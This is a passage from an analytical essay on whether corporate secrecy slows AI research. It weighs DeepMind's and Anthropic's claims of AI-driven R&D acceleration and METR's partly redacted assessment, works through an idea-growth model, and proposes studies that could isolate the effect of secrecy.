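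Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, however, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule.

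Both statements could be true, because AI tools may contribute a great deal to DeepMind's progress without making it faster than before, especially if good ideas are getting harder to find. A faster launch schedule is weak evidence either way, because a company can release the same improvement in smaller steps. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and DeepMind hasn't, the leader's progress is diverging from the field's, and a single average rate would not describe either of them.

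### Progress that outsiders can't measure

Secrecy also hides the evidence needed to measure its effects. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, so METR has seen figures that it can't publish.

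Anthropic's public statements about its speed-up from AI have also differed from its private ones. In a public report in August, the company called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic added in the private version that a speed-up of more than twofold seemed plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

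Unreleased models also make the rate harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A delay before release distorts the measured rate only if the length of the delay changes. If outsiders always see a method six months late, they get the right rate six months late. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the delay grows from two months to eight over two years. In those 24 months, outsiders see only 18 months of progress, so they measure a 5.2-fold gain instead of a ninefold one, or about 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold. If companies started releasing their methods sooner, progress would look faster than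 it was.

Some models are missing from the data. Ho and colleagues could use only about 60% of the models they collected, partly because papers often left out details such as the number of parameters. Epoch AI gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also lacks figures for some recent open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6, so secrecy isn't the only reason for the gaps. But it has figures for most open-weight models of 2025. Recent estimates of efficiency therefore rely heavily on models from developers that follow the frontier, and may partly measure how well those developers copy it.

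### How more research can hide a loss

While companies were publishing less, their compute, staff and revenue were growing quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue can fund more research, though it isn't a measure of research spending. AI assistance, which barely existed in 2020, also contributes. If METR's guess of 80% is right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 18% without that assistance.

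A doubling of research input can easily hide a 25% loss from secrecy. Take the growth equation for ideas, dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ, with λ = 3/4 and φ = 1/4, so that the returns to research effort are 1. Let A, S and δ all start at 1. Research input, S, then doubles, while secrecy makes the same effort produce 25% fewer ideas, which lowers δ to 0.75. New ideas now arrive 0.75 × 2^0.75, or 1.26, times as fast as before. If S then stays constant, efficiency after t years is:

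A = (1 + ¾ · δ · S^(3/4) · t)^(4/3)

After one year, this gives:

| Research input | Efficiency with no secrecy loss | Efficiency with a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Doubled | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Someone who expected efficiency to rise 2.1-fold would see it rise 2.4-fold and might conclude that secrecy was harmless, even though efficiency would have tripled without it. At the start, a 47% increase in research input is enough to offset the loss completely. A field that doubles its input every year reaches that increase in less than seven months.

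A slowdown wouldn't prove that secrecy was harmful either, because with φ below 1, even an open field slows down if research input stops rising.

Adjusting for research input would show whether each unit of effort now produces less, but it could count the harm from secrecy while leaving out a benefit. Companies may spend more on research partly because they can keep the results private, in which case secrecy causes some of the extra input. To estimate the total effect, you would also need to know how much the companies would have spent if they had to publish.

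### Studies that could isolate the effect

DeepMind reportedly embargoes some strategic papers for six months. Researchers could compare how soon rivals used the methods in those papers and in papers that DeepMind published promptly, counting from the day the work was finished. If the embargo delayed uptake by the full six months, rivals weren't learning the methods any other way. If it delayed uptake by only one month, most of the knowledge was leaking out, or rivals were finding it themselves. Papers from other labs that reported the same method during the embargo would be evidence that labs were repeating each other's work.

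Embargoed papers are probably more important than the rest, as the secret wartime patents were. A fairer comparison would match similar kinds of paper from before and after the rules changed, and check whether the gap in uptake changed. It would still miss papers that were never published, and it would measure how quickly methods spread rather than their effect on discovery, which is harder to observe.

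Another approach is to compare subfields that became secretive at different times. By 2023, OpenAI had stopped describing how it trained its main language models, and companies have published little about scaling up reinforcement learning since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Image recognition probably stayed more open. Researchers could track the compute needed to reach a fixed result in each subfield and check whether progress slowed after that subfield became secretive, relative to those that were still open.

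However, companies tend to stop publishing in a subfield when it becomes valuable, which is also when they start spending more on it. Researchers would need figures for staff and experimental compute in each subfield to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of spending. They would also need much more precise estimates of the rate of progress, because the interval of 4 to 25 months for image recognition is wide enough to hide almost any plausible effect of secrecy.

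Researchers could use AI agents to run a randomised experiment. Many groups of agents, each representing a company, would work on the same training problem with equal compute. Some groups would see one another's results immediately, some after a delay, some never, and some would see only the successes. Researchers could then combine the methods found under each rule and measure how much compute they saved. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would test whether sharing matters more when each experiment takes more compute. The results wouldn't capture changes in investment or the knowledge that staff take with them when they change companies.

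The most direct study would need confidential access to several companies. Outside researchers could record when each company found each important method and what it spent on the search, then publish only the totals. That would show how often companies repeat each other's work and how long a method stays private. The study could also measure the share of steps that depend on a rival and the lag before others can build on them, which are the two unknowns in the earlier formula for a chain of advances.

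METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes open its records this far, but on its own terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, partway through the assessment. A study of several companies would need firmer access, because if one withdrew, the study would lose the evidence of what that company had in common with the others.
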